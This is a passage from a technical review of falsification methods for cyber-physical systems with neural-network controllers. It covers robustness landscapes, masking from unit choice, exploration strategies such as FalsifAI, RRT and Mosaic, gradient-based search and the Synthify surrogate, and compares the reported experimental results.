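This shortcut doesn't work for nonlinear plants. A gear change or a valve that only opens past a certain pressure can put the worst input in the middle of the box and create more local minima. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) plots the robustness of the automatic transmission for throttle signals that change linearly from one value at the start to another at 60 seconds. Those two values define the whole search space, so the plot is a single surface, which is neither linear nor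 convex. The robustness surface is also neither linear nor convex for a second system, whose starting point has two coordinates and whose runs must avoid two small squares. Neither system has a neural-network controller.

These plots show that conventional systems can have difficult landscapes, though a non-convex surface can have just one valley. The plots also combine the effects of the plant and the formula, because both specifications have several parts.

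### Do neural controllers add local minima?

A neural controller could make the landscape worse in two ways, the first of which is saturation. In the self-driving task, Shi and colleagues limit the steering signal to between −10 and 10. Wherever the network's raw output is well above 10, a small change in the car's state leaves the steering unchanged. This may flatten the robustness score, but the score can still vary because the car is in a slightly different place. Conventional controllers also saturate, since they drive the same actuators.

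The other is abrupt change. If a network brakes at a gap of 40.0 metres and accelerates at 40.1, two almost identical inputs lead to very different runs, whose robustness may differ sharply.

The project page *RQ2* attributes the failed searches in the 2022 experiment partly to AI controllers having "more local minimum or non-differentiable points". Song and colleagues published only success counts and search effort from that experiment, which don't support this explanation. In their paper, they make the weaker claim that AI controllers have a different structure and decision logic.

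Some of their own results suggest the opposite. The four methods can be compared directly on the lane-keeping controllers, because all of them falsified the conventional controller and three of the DRL ones. The table gives the average number of simulations per successful search.

| Lane-keeping controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 75.4 | 47.8 | 114.8 | 30.8 |
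| PPO | 10.9 | 16.6 | 33.0 | 7.1 |
| A2C | 5.0 | 7.5 | 64.0 | 5.2 |
| SAC | 54.0 | 44.4 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Every method needed fewer simulations on each of these DRL controllers than on the conventional one, so a neural controller does not always make the search harder. The table does not prove that the DRL controllers have smoother landscapes, because failing inputs may just be more common for these networks.

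Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to measuring the effect. They trained three DRL algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks, then shifted the starting state by a distance of 0.0001 and measured how quickly the runs separated. The result is a Lyapunov exponent λ, defined so that the distance between two runs changes roughly as

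$$d(t) \approx d(0)\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Nearby runs converge when the exponent is negative and separate exponentially when it is positive. Without control action, the exponent was zero on every task, so the differences came from the controllers.

On the three simple tasks, two with a cart-pole and one with a point mass, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic behaviour. On the four tasks with simulated walking and running robots, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. In one walking task, tilting the robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge clearly after 50 steps and substantially changed the total reward. Young and Pugeault plotted the total reward against the size of such a shift and found that the reward rose and fell sharply.

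A search would struggle on a surface like that, because the score of one input is little help in predicting the score of its neighbour. However, the study measured reward, which adds up over the whole run, whereas STL robustness often depends on a single instant. It also had no conventional controllers for comparison, so it is not evidence that learned controllers are worse than hand-designed ones. Its cart-pole results even suggest that a network can smooth the landscape. Too much smoothing can cause a different problem, though. If every start leads to nearly the same motion and the requirement covers only the end of the run, the robustness is almost flat.

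### Masking and the choice of unit

The self-driving requirement joins a heading limit of 90 degrees, or about 1.57 radians, with a distance limit of 2 metres. With η for the heading in radians and d for the distance from the centre line, the robustness at one instant is

$$\min(1.57 - |\eta|,\; 2 - |d|)$$

With the heading η in radians, the heading margin is smaller than the distance margin until the distance from the centre in metres exceeds |η| by 0.43. In degrees, the heading margin is 90 − |η|, which is smaller than the distance margin only if |η| exceeds 88 plus the distance in metres, so the distance almost always determines the score.

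| Heading | Distance | Robustness with radians | Robustness with degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 m | 1.57 (heading) | 2.0 (distance) |
| 30° | 0.5 m | 1.05 (heading) | 1.5 (distance) |
| 60° | 0.5 m | 0.52 (heading) | 1.5 (distance) |
| 10° | 1.2 m | 0.80 (distance) | 0.8 (distance) |
| 89° | 0.5 m | 0.02 (heading) | 1.0 (heading) |

If the angle is measured in radians, turning from 30 to 60 degrees halves the robustness. In degrees, the same turn leaves the robustness at 1.5, because the distance margin is smaller than the angle margin and masks the progress. The search therefore moves in different directions depending on the unit, even though the requirement and its counterexamples are the same.

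In 50 trials on this task, PSY-TaLiRo violated both heading limits but neither distance limit. Shi and colleagues explain that a search tends to keep exploiting whichever sub-specification is easiest to violate. Masking would produce the same pattern if the simulation measured heading in radians. The paper gives the limit as 90 degrees, but the program may still have used radians.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. It affects "or" as well, except that there the larger margin hides the smaller one. One of their examples requires a car to go faster than 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness at one instant is

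$$\max(4000 - \text{rpm},\; \text{speed} - 20)$$

At an engine speed of 3,000 revolutions per minute and a car speed of 50, the two values are 1,000 and 30. The car's speed has no effect on the score until the engine passes 3,970 revolutions per minute. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour turns the 1,000 into 60,000 and worsens the imbalance.

To measure how much differences in scale hinder the search, Zhang and colleagues multiplied one signal and its limit by a constant, which changes the unit but not the problem. The specification below requires the automatic transmission model to keep vehicle speed under 135 and engine speed under 4,780 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. The table shows how many of 30 searches found a violation.

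| Speed values multiplied by | Breach with CMA-ES | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 29 |

A careful tester might try to fix the problem by multiplying the speed by 10, which gives the two signals similar sizes, but Breach then failed every time. At a speed of 100 and 4,700 revolutions per minute, the original margins are 35 and 80, so speed decides the score. After the change they are 350 and 80, so the engine decides. Zhang and colleagues monitored Breach and found that it was searching for a way to push the engine past 4,780, which is impossible in this model. The new unit had in effect created a local optimum. A good scale lets the breakable requirement decide the score, but the tester does not know in advance which requirement that is.

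### Choosing one requirement at a time

The bandit method in the table avoids combining the margins. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between trying each machine and using the best one so far. Here each of the two sub-specifications is a machine. In each round, the method picks one, runs a step of CMA-ES on that sub-specification's robustness alone, and records a reward called the hill-climbing gain:

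$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{\rho_i^{\max} - \rho_i^{\text{last}}}{\rho_i^{\max}}$$

The numerator is the highest robustness recorded for sub-specification i minus the latest value. If robustness fell from a high of 100 to 40, the gain is 0.6. In a unit that makes the numbers ten times as large, the fall is from 1,000 to 400 and the gain is still 0.6.

The version in the table uses a rule called UCB1. In round k it picks the sub-specification with the highest value of

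$$R_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k-1)}{N_i}}$$

R_i is the average gain so far, N_i is the number of times the method has picked i, and c is a constant. After 100 rounds, a sub-specification with 10 picks gets a bonus of 0.96c and one with 90 picks gets 0.32c, so the method keeps returning to the one with fewer picks. The bonus matters because the gain measures progress toward a violation, not whether one is possible. If the engine's margin falls from 3,000 to 60, the gain is 0.98, even though the engine can never cross its limit.

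An "or" is violated only when both of its parts are false at the same moment. The method therefore measures each part only at moments when the other part is false. This works only if such moments are reasonably easy to find.

The method also helped without artificial scaling. Zhang and colleagues tested 60 variants of 11 specifications in their ordinary units, and the UCB1 version had a higher average success count than Breach on all 11. On the rule about speed and engine revolutions, Breach succeeded in an average of 14.1 of 30 searches across eight speed limits, and the UCB1 version in 28.2. The gain was much smaller on one fuel-control rule, from 14.4 to 16.4. The experiment included only one neural controller, for the levitating magnet, and its two averages rose from 20.8 to 22.6 and from 27.2 to 30.

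The published method handles only two sub-specifications, while the cart-pole task has eight and the eight-car platoon has 30. Shi and colleagues later applied a related way of sampling sub-specifications to DRL controllers.

### The odds of escape

Suppose simulated annealing can leave a local minimum only through a step that raises the robustness by 0.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts that step with probability e^(−0.3/0.1) = e^(−3), or about 5%. At 0.02 the probability is e^(−15), about one in three million.

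Splitting the climb into smaller steps does not improve these odds much. At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts a step up of 0.1 with a probability of 37%, so the probability of accepting three in a row is 0.37³, again about 5%. The search may also move back down between steps. A larger change to the input can help more, because it may land beyond the ridge without passing over it.

The temperature also falls during the search. If it starts at 0.1 and drops by 5% after each proposal, and every proposal is a step up of 0.3, the chance of ever accepting one is only about 25%. Nearly all of that chance comes in the first 15 proposals, after which the search needs a restart to escape the local optimum.

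The value of restarts depends on how much of the search space fails. If a random start lands directly in the failing region 2% of the time, the number n of starts needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 starts. If each start takes one simulation, this is just random sampling, and it fits within a budget of 300.

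Searching downhill from each start can reach a failure from farther away, but it takes more simulations per start. If 20% of starts lie on a slope that leads down to a violation, and each descent takes 20 simulations, then 14 restarts give a 95% chance of success and take up to 280 simulations. Random sampling needs fewer simulations when failures are common, but it needs about 4,300 for the same chance of success if only 0.07% of inputs fail. The downhill search still needs at most 280, as long as 20% of starts lead to a violation. Downhill search is therefore most useful when failures are rare but have wide slopes around them.

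### How to diagnose a stalled search

The easiest check is to save the robustness of every simulation, including those from failed searches, and plot it. If the curve is still falling when the budget ends, the tester should run more simulations. If the curve is level, the tester should vary the best input slightly to see whether the robustness rises or stays the same.

Restarting the search from many random points can show whether the landscape has several local minima. It does if the searches end at different inputs with clearly different positive robustness, and no small change to any of these inputs lowers its robustness. If the searches all end at the same input, either the controller has no failure in the allowed range, or the region from which the search would descend to a failure is too small for any of the starting points to have landed in it.

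Random sampling with the same budget provides a baseline. If it finds a lower robustness value than the guided search, the guidance is making the search worse, perhaps because of masking. Repeating the search with one signal in a different unit tests for masking directly, since a change of unit should not affect the success rate.

A line plot shows what lies between two inputs. The tester takes the stalled input A and a better input B, such as a known counterexample, and simulates mixtures of them:

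$$x(s) = (1-s)\,A + s\,B, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Testing fifty values of s takes fifty simulations. If the robustness rises before it falls, a ridge separates A from B on that line, although a path around it may exist. If the robustness is level near A, the search was probably in a flat region. If it falls from the start, A was not a local minimum. The near miss on the transmission's speed limit is probably an example, because even a slight increase in its fourth throttle value should raise the speed at 20 seconds. A search that ended there would have stopped too early.

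A random walk gives a broader picture. Sahin and colleagues start from a random test, make up to about 1,000 small random changes in a row and record the score after each. Applied to robustness, the autocorrelation compares values that are s steps apart:

$$r(s) = \frac{\sum_i (\rho_i - \bar\rho)(\rho_{i+s} - \bar\rho)}{\sum_i (\rho_i - \bar\rho)^2}$$

A value near 1 for small s indicates a smooth landscape, and a value near 0 indicates a rugged one. The share of steps that leave the robustness unchanged indicates how much of the landscape is flat.

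A researcher could test whether learned controllers add local minima by keeping the plant, specification and input range fixed, swapping only the controller, and running the same searches from the same starting points. With 100 starts and 300 simulations per start, this takes 30,000 simulations per controller, slightly fewer than Song and colleagues ran on each DRL controller that no method falsified.

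## Does wider exploration get the search unstuck?

A random restart can free a search from a local optimum, but it may land in a region the search has already covered. Some falsifiers therefore use part of their budget to look for runs that differ from all earlier ones, then minimise robustness from there. Depending on the method, the difference may be in the input signal, the activity of the network's neurons or the motion of the plant.

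### Looking for new neuron behaviour

In 2022, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, in *FalsifAI*, proposed using the network itself to decide where to search. One of them, Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the method as two loops:

- The outer loop explores. It generates input signals, simulates them and keeps those that make the network's neurons do something new.
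- The inner loop takes one of these signals and searches near it for a violation, using an ordinary optimiser to reduce the robustness.

The outer loop needs a precise definition of "something new". Earlier work on image classifiers counted a neuron as covered once its output exceeded a threshold. A controller runs at every time step, so each neuron's output is a signal that varies during the run. FalsifAI has eight coverage criteria, in three groups, that take time into account.

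| Group | Criterion | A neuron counts as covered if its output |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Instant Neuron Coverage | exceeds a threshold at some moment |
| Instant | Instant Top-k Neuron Coverage | is among the k highest in its layer at some moment |
| Interval | Timed Neuron Coverage | stays above a threshold for a given duration |
| Interval | Timed Top-k Neuron Coverage | is among the k highest in its layer over several time steps |
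| Rate of change | Positive Differential Neuron Coverage | rises by more than a threshold within a given interval |
| Rate of change | Negative Differential Neuron Coverage | falls by more than a threshold within a given interval |
| Rate of change | Monotonic Increase Neuron Coverage | keeps rising over an interval |
| Rate of change | Monotonic Decrease Neuron Coverage | keeps falling over an interval |

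Write a(t) for a neuron's output at time t, h for the threshold, L for the required duration and I for the length of the interval. One criterion from each group then reads:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Instant:}\quad & a(t) > h \ \text{ for some } t\\
\text{Timed:}\quad & a(s) > h \ \text{ for all } s \in [t,\, t+L], \text{ for some } t\\
\text{Positive Differential:}\quad & a(t_2) - a(t_1) > h \ \text{ for some } t_1 < t_2 \le t_1 + I
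\end{aligned}$$

The coverage of a set of test inputs is the share of neurons that meet the condition in at least one run. The invented example below has three neurons, a threshold of 0.5, a required duration of 2 seconds and an interval of 1 second.

| Neuron | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Instant | Timed | Positive Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
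| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No | No | No |

Instant coverage treats neurons A and B alike, although A spikes briefly and B is active throughout. The other two criteria distinguish between them. An input that kept A active for 2 seconds would not increase instant coverage, but it would increase timed coverage, so the outer loop would keep it.

Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on 18 neural-network controllers for three systems (adaptive cruise control, engine fuel control and a DC-to-DC power converter), using six specifications and more than 12,000 runs. They also built Fal_Inp, a version whose outer loop tries to cover the input space and ignores the neurons. Their poster charts the results for one cruise-control specification, with six controllers and 30 searches on each. FalsifAI significantly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo but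 was not always better than Fal_Inp.

These controllers are probably not DRL controllers. The *FalsifAI* code repository has a training data set for each system, stored beside a model of the original system. The model's file name refers to model predictive control for the cruise-control system and to PID for the converter. This suggests that the networks learned to imitate conventional controllers. A network trained by imitation may fail differently from one trained by trial and error, so the results may not apply to DRL.

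### Is it worth looking inside the network?

Fal_Inp is the most informative comparison because it explores widely without using the neurons. If it does nearly as well as FalsifAI, most of FalsifAI's advantage over Breach and S-TaLiRo comes from wide exploration rather than the network's internals. Lyu describes FalsifAI's performance as close to or better than Fal_Inp's. According to the poster, the eight neuron criteria guide the search better than input coverage does. Both can be true if neuron coverage wins on more problems than it loses, but together they suggest that its benefit over input coverage is modest.

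Neuron coverage probably adds little to what a tester can learn from the plant's signals. A neuron's output depends on the controller's inputs, so new neuron behaviour usually means that the plant has reached a new situation, which the tester could often detect from those signals alone. Coverage can also saturate. In a network with 60 neurons, instant coverage can rise at most 60 times, and once every neuron has crossed the threshold, the tester can no longer use it to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The timed and differential criteria are harder to saturate, but the tester has to choose their thresholds and durations by hand.

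Researchers have disputed the value of neuron coverage for years. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where tests cannot reveal an error in a line of code they never execute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and traces the neural version to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool that treated neurons like program statements. The assumption is that tests with higher coverage are more likely to uncover errors.

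The analogy is weak because a line of code often does one identifiable job, whereas a network's output usually depends on many neurons acting together. A test suite can activate every neuron separately and still miss the combination that causes a failure.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption by modifying algorithms that generate misleading inputs for neural networks so that the inputs would also increase neuron coverage. Increasing coverage led to test suites that detected fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural. Guo and colleagues link a slight drop in publications in 2021 to growing scepticism about coverage. Research picked up again from 2022 with new criteria, some of which measure how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. Guo and colleagues still list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

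The criticism applies less to FalsifAI, because it uses coverage only to choose where to search. A run still counts as a failure only if it violates the specification, so a poor coverage criterion wastes simulations but cannot produce a false counterexample. If the search finds no failures, though, high coverage would be weak evidence that the controller is safe.

### Coarse inputs first

A falsifier can also explore inputs systematically by building them up in segments. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) arranges all possible inputs as a tree. The root is an empty signal and each branch adds a segment of constant input, so a path from the root is the beginning of an input signal.

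The segments come in levels of increasing detail. For the automatic transmission's throttle and brake, the levels would include:

| Level | Pedal settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pedals at an extreme | 4 |
| 1 | One pedal at an extreme, the other halfway | 4 |
| 2 | One pedal at an extreme and the other at a quarter or three quarters, or both halfway | 9 |
| 3 | Finer settings | 20 |
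| 10 | Much finer settings | 4,352 |

The search strongly favors coarse segments at first and moves to finer ones as it uses up the coarse ones. It adds detail mainly in the parts of the signal where it seems necessary, so it avoids searching the whole input space at the finest level.

Building the signal in order also lets the search check after each segment whether the rest of the input could still change the verdict. If the car has already broken its speed limit, the search can stop with a counterexample. If the limit applies only to the first 20 seconds and the car has stayed within it for that long, the search can abandon the run and start another.

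The two-layered method that Zhang, Ernst and colleagues published in 2018 divides the range of each input segment into regions, uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which sequences of regions to simulate more, and runs a local descent optimiser within them. Restricting the optimiser to one sequence of regions at a time prevents it from using all the simulations around a single local minimum.

Both methods spread their simulations over the inputs, but very different inputs can produce almost the same run, as happens in cruise control when the lead car pulls away. A search can therefore cover many inputs but few kinds of behaviour.

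### Exploring what the system does

In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) explore the plant's outputs instead. They give an example of masking, in which robustness misleads the search. One requirement for the automatic transmission is that if the engine reaches 4,770 revolutions per minute, it must stay above 1,000 for the next second. CMA-ES found a violation in 12 of 50 searches after 2,500 simulations. Ernst and Fejlek then joined this requirement with "and" to a second one about the car's speed. The same counterexample also violates the combined requirement, but CMA-ES found it in none of 50 searches. The speed margin is usually much smaller than the engine margin, so it determines the score.

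Their alternative comes from robotics, where planners use a method called a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) to find routes around obstacles. The original algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random target, which is an output value at some time.
2. Find the point closest to the target among all those that earlier runs have reached.
3. Continue from that point with a random input.
4. Add the new point to the tree.

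Step 2 favours isolated points. Suppose a system's output can lie anywhere from 0 to 20 and earlier runs have reached 0, 1 and 10. Every target above 5.5 is closest to 10, so the search continues from 10 with probability 72.5%, from 1 with 25% and from 0 with 2.5%. The set of targets closest to a point is called its Voronoi cell, so this preference is known as the Voronoi bias. It pushes the tree into unexplored regions without using robustness.

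Ernst and Fejlek identify two problems with using this algorithm for falsification. First, a black-box simulator usually cannot start from the middle of an earlier run, so the search has to repeat the run from the beginning each time. Stopping each run as soon as the search has added the new point saves only about half the simulation time on average.

The second problem is that the tree explores individual output values, but a specification may depend on the whole signal. In their example, the input sets how fast the output rises or falls, by at most 1 unit per second for 30 seconds. Under the specification, an output that ever exceeds 6 must never drop to −6, so a violating run has to reach both values. The tree soon contains runs that go straight up and others that go straight down. When the search picks a target near −6, the closest point belongs to a run that went straight down, so the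 search extends that run and rarely brings down one that has already reached 6.

Ernst and Fejlek solve both problems by storing whole runs. Their method picks a random target feature, finds the stored run whose output signal best matches it, adds a random disturbance to that run's entire input and simulates the result from the start. They report that the method is competitive with other falsifiers and solves some problems that are difficult for earlier methods. Because the exploration does not depend on a specification, one set of runs can test several specifications.

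Exploring outputs still leaves the problem of units, because the method has to measure the distance between outputs. A simple distance that combines car speed with engine revolutions would depend almost entirely on the revolutions. The search also doesn't measure whether it is getting closer to a violation. Ernst and Fejlek suggest using its runs as starting points for an optimiser, much as FalsifAI does with its queue of signals. Curiosity-driven fuzzing also looks for unfamiliar behaviour, but usually without an STL specification.

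### How much exploration is enough?

Simulations used for exploration leave fewer for reducing robustness. Two studies that include DRL controllers allow some comparison of ways to divide the simulation budget between the two.

*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) first builds a simplified model of the controller and plant together. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions possible in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Each state in the model stands for many similar states of the real system. Mosaic uses the model to find suspicious regions and then searches them with an optimiser. It can also use the model to monitor the system during operation.

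Xie and colleagues compared Mosaic with Breach, purely random sampling, and a version of Mosaic that explores at random before optimising. They ran each method 30 times on each of 16 falsification problems, and ranked the methods by falsification rate and then by the number of simulations. Mosaic came first on 13 problems. On nine of those, it had a strictly higher falsification rate than every other method, and on the other four it came first because it needed fewer simulations.

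The map helped on most problems, but the version with random exploration followed by optimisation beat Mosaic on two of the remaining ones, including one with a DDPG cruise controller. Xie and colleagues suggest that Mosaic may have spent too long looking for suspicious regions. Breach did best on the last problem, which used a SAC cruise controller, by one successful search. Purely random sampling was the worst method overall.

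*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) tests a car on a winding track. A network trained with SAC steers the car using an image from a laser scanner. This image depends on where the car is, so the falsifier cannot choose it freely and instead changes the positions of the obstacles.

Their method, called meta-planning, also builds a tree. Each node contains an obstacle layout and the run it produced, and each branch moves some of the obstacles. In the RRT versions, the search extends the layout whose run came closest to a crash 80% of the time and explores the rest of the time. The greedy version always extends the layout whose run came closest to a crash.

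The method also reuses parts of earlier simulations. Moving an obstacle near the end of the track doesn't affect the car until its scanner can detect the obstacle, so the simulator returns to that moment and repeats only the rest of the run. Elimelech and colleagues can do this because they wrote a simulator that supports it, which avoids the first of the two problems that Ernst and Fejlek describe.

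The table shows the average number of layouts tested before the first failure, followed by the number of control steps simulated. Each average covers 20 searches.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84; 3,009 | 182; 11,564 | 240; 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96; 3,457 | 193; 12,586 | 211; 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59; 2,199 | 123; 7,901 | 156; 14,411 |
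| Random tree | 112; 3,354 | 133; 6,537 | 197; 12,673 |
| Greedy tree | 78; 2,509 | 115; 5,503 | 143; 10,372 |
| Simplified RRT | 57; 1,766 | 96; 4,703 | 110; 7,518 |
| Full RRT | 72; 2,397 | 88; 4,524 | 120; 8,250 |

The most direct evidence on local optima comes from comparing the greedy tree with the simplified RRT. Both build the same kind of tree and move obstacles in the same way, but only the RRT uses a fifth of its choices to explore. It needed 30% fewer control steps than the greedy tree on the short track, 15% fewer on the medium one and 28% fewer on the long one. The random tree, which ignores how close the car came to a crash, did worse than both. Combining descent with exploration therefore worked better than either alone.

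The differences may be partly due to chance. With uniform sampling, the number of tests before the first failure varies so much that an average over 20 searches has a standard error of about 22%. The other methods may vary just as much. The RRT did better than the greedy tree on all three tracks, but chance alone could explain the difference on any one of them.

Most of the simplified RRT's advantage over random sampling on the long track came from testing fewer layouts, 110 instead of 240. Reusing simulations also reduced the average number of control steps simulated per test, from about 91 to 68. On the short track, only the simplified RRT did better than Bayesian optimisation, although Elimelech and colleagues write that all the versions guided by closeness to a crash clearly outperformed it. They also caution that different methods may suit different problems.

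This controller is also fairly easy to break. Random sampling needed an average of 240 layouts on the long track, so roughly one random layout in 240 makes the car fail. The experiment shows that guided exploration needs fewer simulations to find failures in a DRL controller when those failures are fairly common. It does not test whether exploration can find a failure that standard methods miss entirely, as S-TaLiRo missed the one in the fuel-control PPO controller.

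### An opponent that learns to explore

Chang and colleagues identify local minima as a weakness of sampling methods and replace the sampler with a DRL agent. The system they test has conventional cruise control and lane changing. The agent drives a car in front of the vehicles under test and tries to make them crash into each other while staying safe itself. It receives 346 numbers from laser scanners and controls the car's steering and acceleration.

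During a run, the agent's reward depends on its speed and forward progress. Robustness matters only at the end, when it determines whether the agent receives the success or failure reward. The agent therefore does not descend the robustness surface step by step and cannot get stuck on it in the usual way. However, training can settle into a local optimum of its own, where the agent keeps causing the same kind of crash, as Kuutti and colleagues found with their searching agent.

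On the multi-lane road, the agent found more counterexamples per simulation than cross-entropy, but each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy. As a result, cross-entropy found about 3.2 counterexamples per minute and the agent about 1.3. The gap was much larger in the single lane, where cross-entropy found 8.8 per minute and the agent 0.9.

The agent's multi-lane crashes had an average risk score of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for cross-entropy. The score is based on braking, impact speed and the distance between the vehicles. The agent's crashes were not consistently more varied. Learning may therefore be worthwhile when a tester wants more serious crashes, but there is no sign in these results that it reaches regions that sampling cannot.

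### Descending faster

Another approach improves the descent itself. In *Gray-Box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2019), Yaghoubi and Fainekos use gradients to search for inputs that make a closed-loop system containing a neural network violate its specification. "Gray-box" means the search uses some internal information, such as the network's gradients, but doesn't need a complete mathematical model of the system.

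The principle is easiest to see when the search varies only the initial state. Let x_k be the plant's state at step k, and suppose that the smallest margin h occurs at step m. A small change in the state affects the next state in two ways, directly through the plant (A_k) and through the network's response to the change (K_k), which then acts on the plant (B_k). The chain rule multiplies these effects over the run:

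$$\frac{d\rho}{dx_0} = \nabla h(x_m)^{\top}\,(A_{m-1} + B_{m-1}K_{m-1})\cdots(A_0 + B_0K_0)$$

The result shows which direction in the space of initial states reduces the robustness fastest. A black-box search can estimate the same gradient by changing one number in the initial state at a time, but with ten numbers that takes 11 simulations. Computing the gradient directly takes only one simulation, plus calculating the matrices along the run.

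A gradient search still uses only local information. In the earlier example with two valleys, where the robustness is +1 at x = 2 and −1 at x = 8, a gradient search starting at x = 3 moves efficiently to x = 2 and stops there. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combine their method with random search and report that the combination outperforms simulated annealing.

Faster descent and better exploration both help in the earlier restart example, where 20% of starting points lead down to a violation and each descent takes 20 simulations. Without either improvement, a 95% chance of finding a violation takes 14 starts, or 280 simulations. If gradients cut each descent to five simulations, the same 280 simulations allow 56 starts, which is enough even if only about 5% of starting points lead to a violation. If better exploration instead raises the share of starting points that lead to a violation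 from 20% to 40%, six starts are enough, or 120 simulations at 20 per descent. Neither improvement helps if no starting point leads down to a violation.

The two could work together, with gradients replacing the optimiser in FalsifAI's inner loop. The developer of a DRL controller normally has the weights needed to compute the network's part of the gradient. The plant's part can be harder, because a gear change or a valve that snaps open makes the run jump, and the slope on one side of the jump cannot be used to predict behaviour on the other. Controller saturation is a separate problem. While the steering is at its limit, small changes in the state do not alter the command, so K_k is zero and the gradient does not show how the network would steer if it came off the limit.

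## Can a cheaper substitute find more failures?

A falsifier has to run the controller at every step of every simulation, which is slow when the controller is a large network. Shi and colleagues timed 50 PSY-TaLiRo searches on the self-driving task. The network took 408.7 seconds (78.8% of the run time), the plant 73.8 and the search algorithm 36.1. A surrogate can reduce this time by replacing the network, the simulator or the whole closed loop.

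### A linear program in place of the network

Synthify, the falsifier that Shi and colleagues built for DRL controllers, replaces the network with a very small program. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear program whose outputs resemble the network's.
2. Pick one sub-specification from the combined requirement.
3. Search for a violation with simulated annealing, with the program controlling the plant.
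4. If a run fails, repeat it with the real network. If it fails again, report a counterexample.
5. If the real network passes, adjust the program to behave more like the network on that input, and continue.

The program computes each output as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. For the self-driving task, with heading η and distance d from the centre line, the whole program is:

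```
def self_driving(η, d):
    return 0.20706786*η - 0.31286586*d - 0.27174068
```

These three numbers replace about 126,500 weights in the network.

An evolution strategy finds the numbers without needing any gradients. It starts with random coefficients θ and creates 50 variants, using 25 random changes and their exact opposites. It then compares each variant's outputs with the network's, standardises the 50 scores and updates the coefficients:

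$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i N_i$$

N_i is the random change in variant i, R_i is its score, m is the number of variants, σ is the size of the noise and α is the learning rate. If raising a coefficient improves the match and lowering it makes the match worse, both variants push the coefficient up. Shi and colleagues define the score as the distance between the two sets of outputs, but the plus sign in the formula is correct only if a higher score means a closer match.

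The adjustment in step 5 uses the same formula, starting from the current program and the input that caused the false hit. Synthify makes this adjustment once per false hit, with a learning rate 50 times smaller, so that the program does not overfit to a single input.

Synthify picks a sub-specification with an ε-greedy rule. It picks one at random with probability ε, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.9, and otherwise picks the one with the lowest robustness so far.

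### Results on eight DRL controllers

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on the eight Python tasks in two experiments, each repeated ten times. One allowed 50 searches of up to 100 annealing steps each, and the other allowed ten minutes. The table lists the averages, with PSY-TaLiRo first and Synthify second.

| Task | Falsification rate | Counterexamples in 10 minutes | Sub-specification coverage |
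|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99.8%; 100% | 99.8; 561.1 | 50.0%; 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 0%; 100% | 0; 23.9 | 0%; 25.0% |
| Quadcopter | 99.0%; 100% | 82.4; 177.1 | 75.0%; 100% |
| Self-driving | 96.2%; 100% | 59.9; 150.9 | 50.0%; 100% |
| Lane keeping | 0%; 100% | 0; 159.3 | 0%; 90.0% |
| 4-car platoon | 42.0%; 100% | 5.7; 626.6 | 7.1%; 76.4% |
| 8-car platoon | 0%; 100% | 0; 472.0 | 0%; 81.0% |
| Oscillator | 99.0%; 100% | 90.1; 470.7 | 100%; 100% |
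| Average | 54.5%; 100% | 42.2; 330.2 | 35.3%; 83.9% |

Nearly all of the difference in falsification rate comes from four tasks: the pendulum, lane keeping and the two platoons.

Sub-specification coverage is the share of the separate requirements that at least one counterexample violates. For example, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of two of the four self-driving limits, so its coverage there was 50%.

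The average coverage gives the oscillator's single requirement as much weight as the eight-car platoon's 30 requirements combined. With all 67 requirements weighted equally, coverage is about 16% for PSY-TaLiRo and 82% for Synthify. Some requirements may be impossible to violate, so coverage below 100% is not necessarily a fault in the search.

Shi and colleagues report that Synthify found a violation 12.8 times faster on the five tasks that both tools could falsify, averaging 2.6 seconds instead of 33.2. Most of this gain comes from the four-car platoon, where Synthify took 1.0 second instead of 129.2. On the other four tasks, it was about three times faster.

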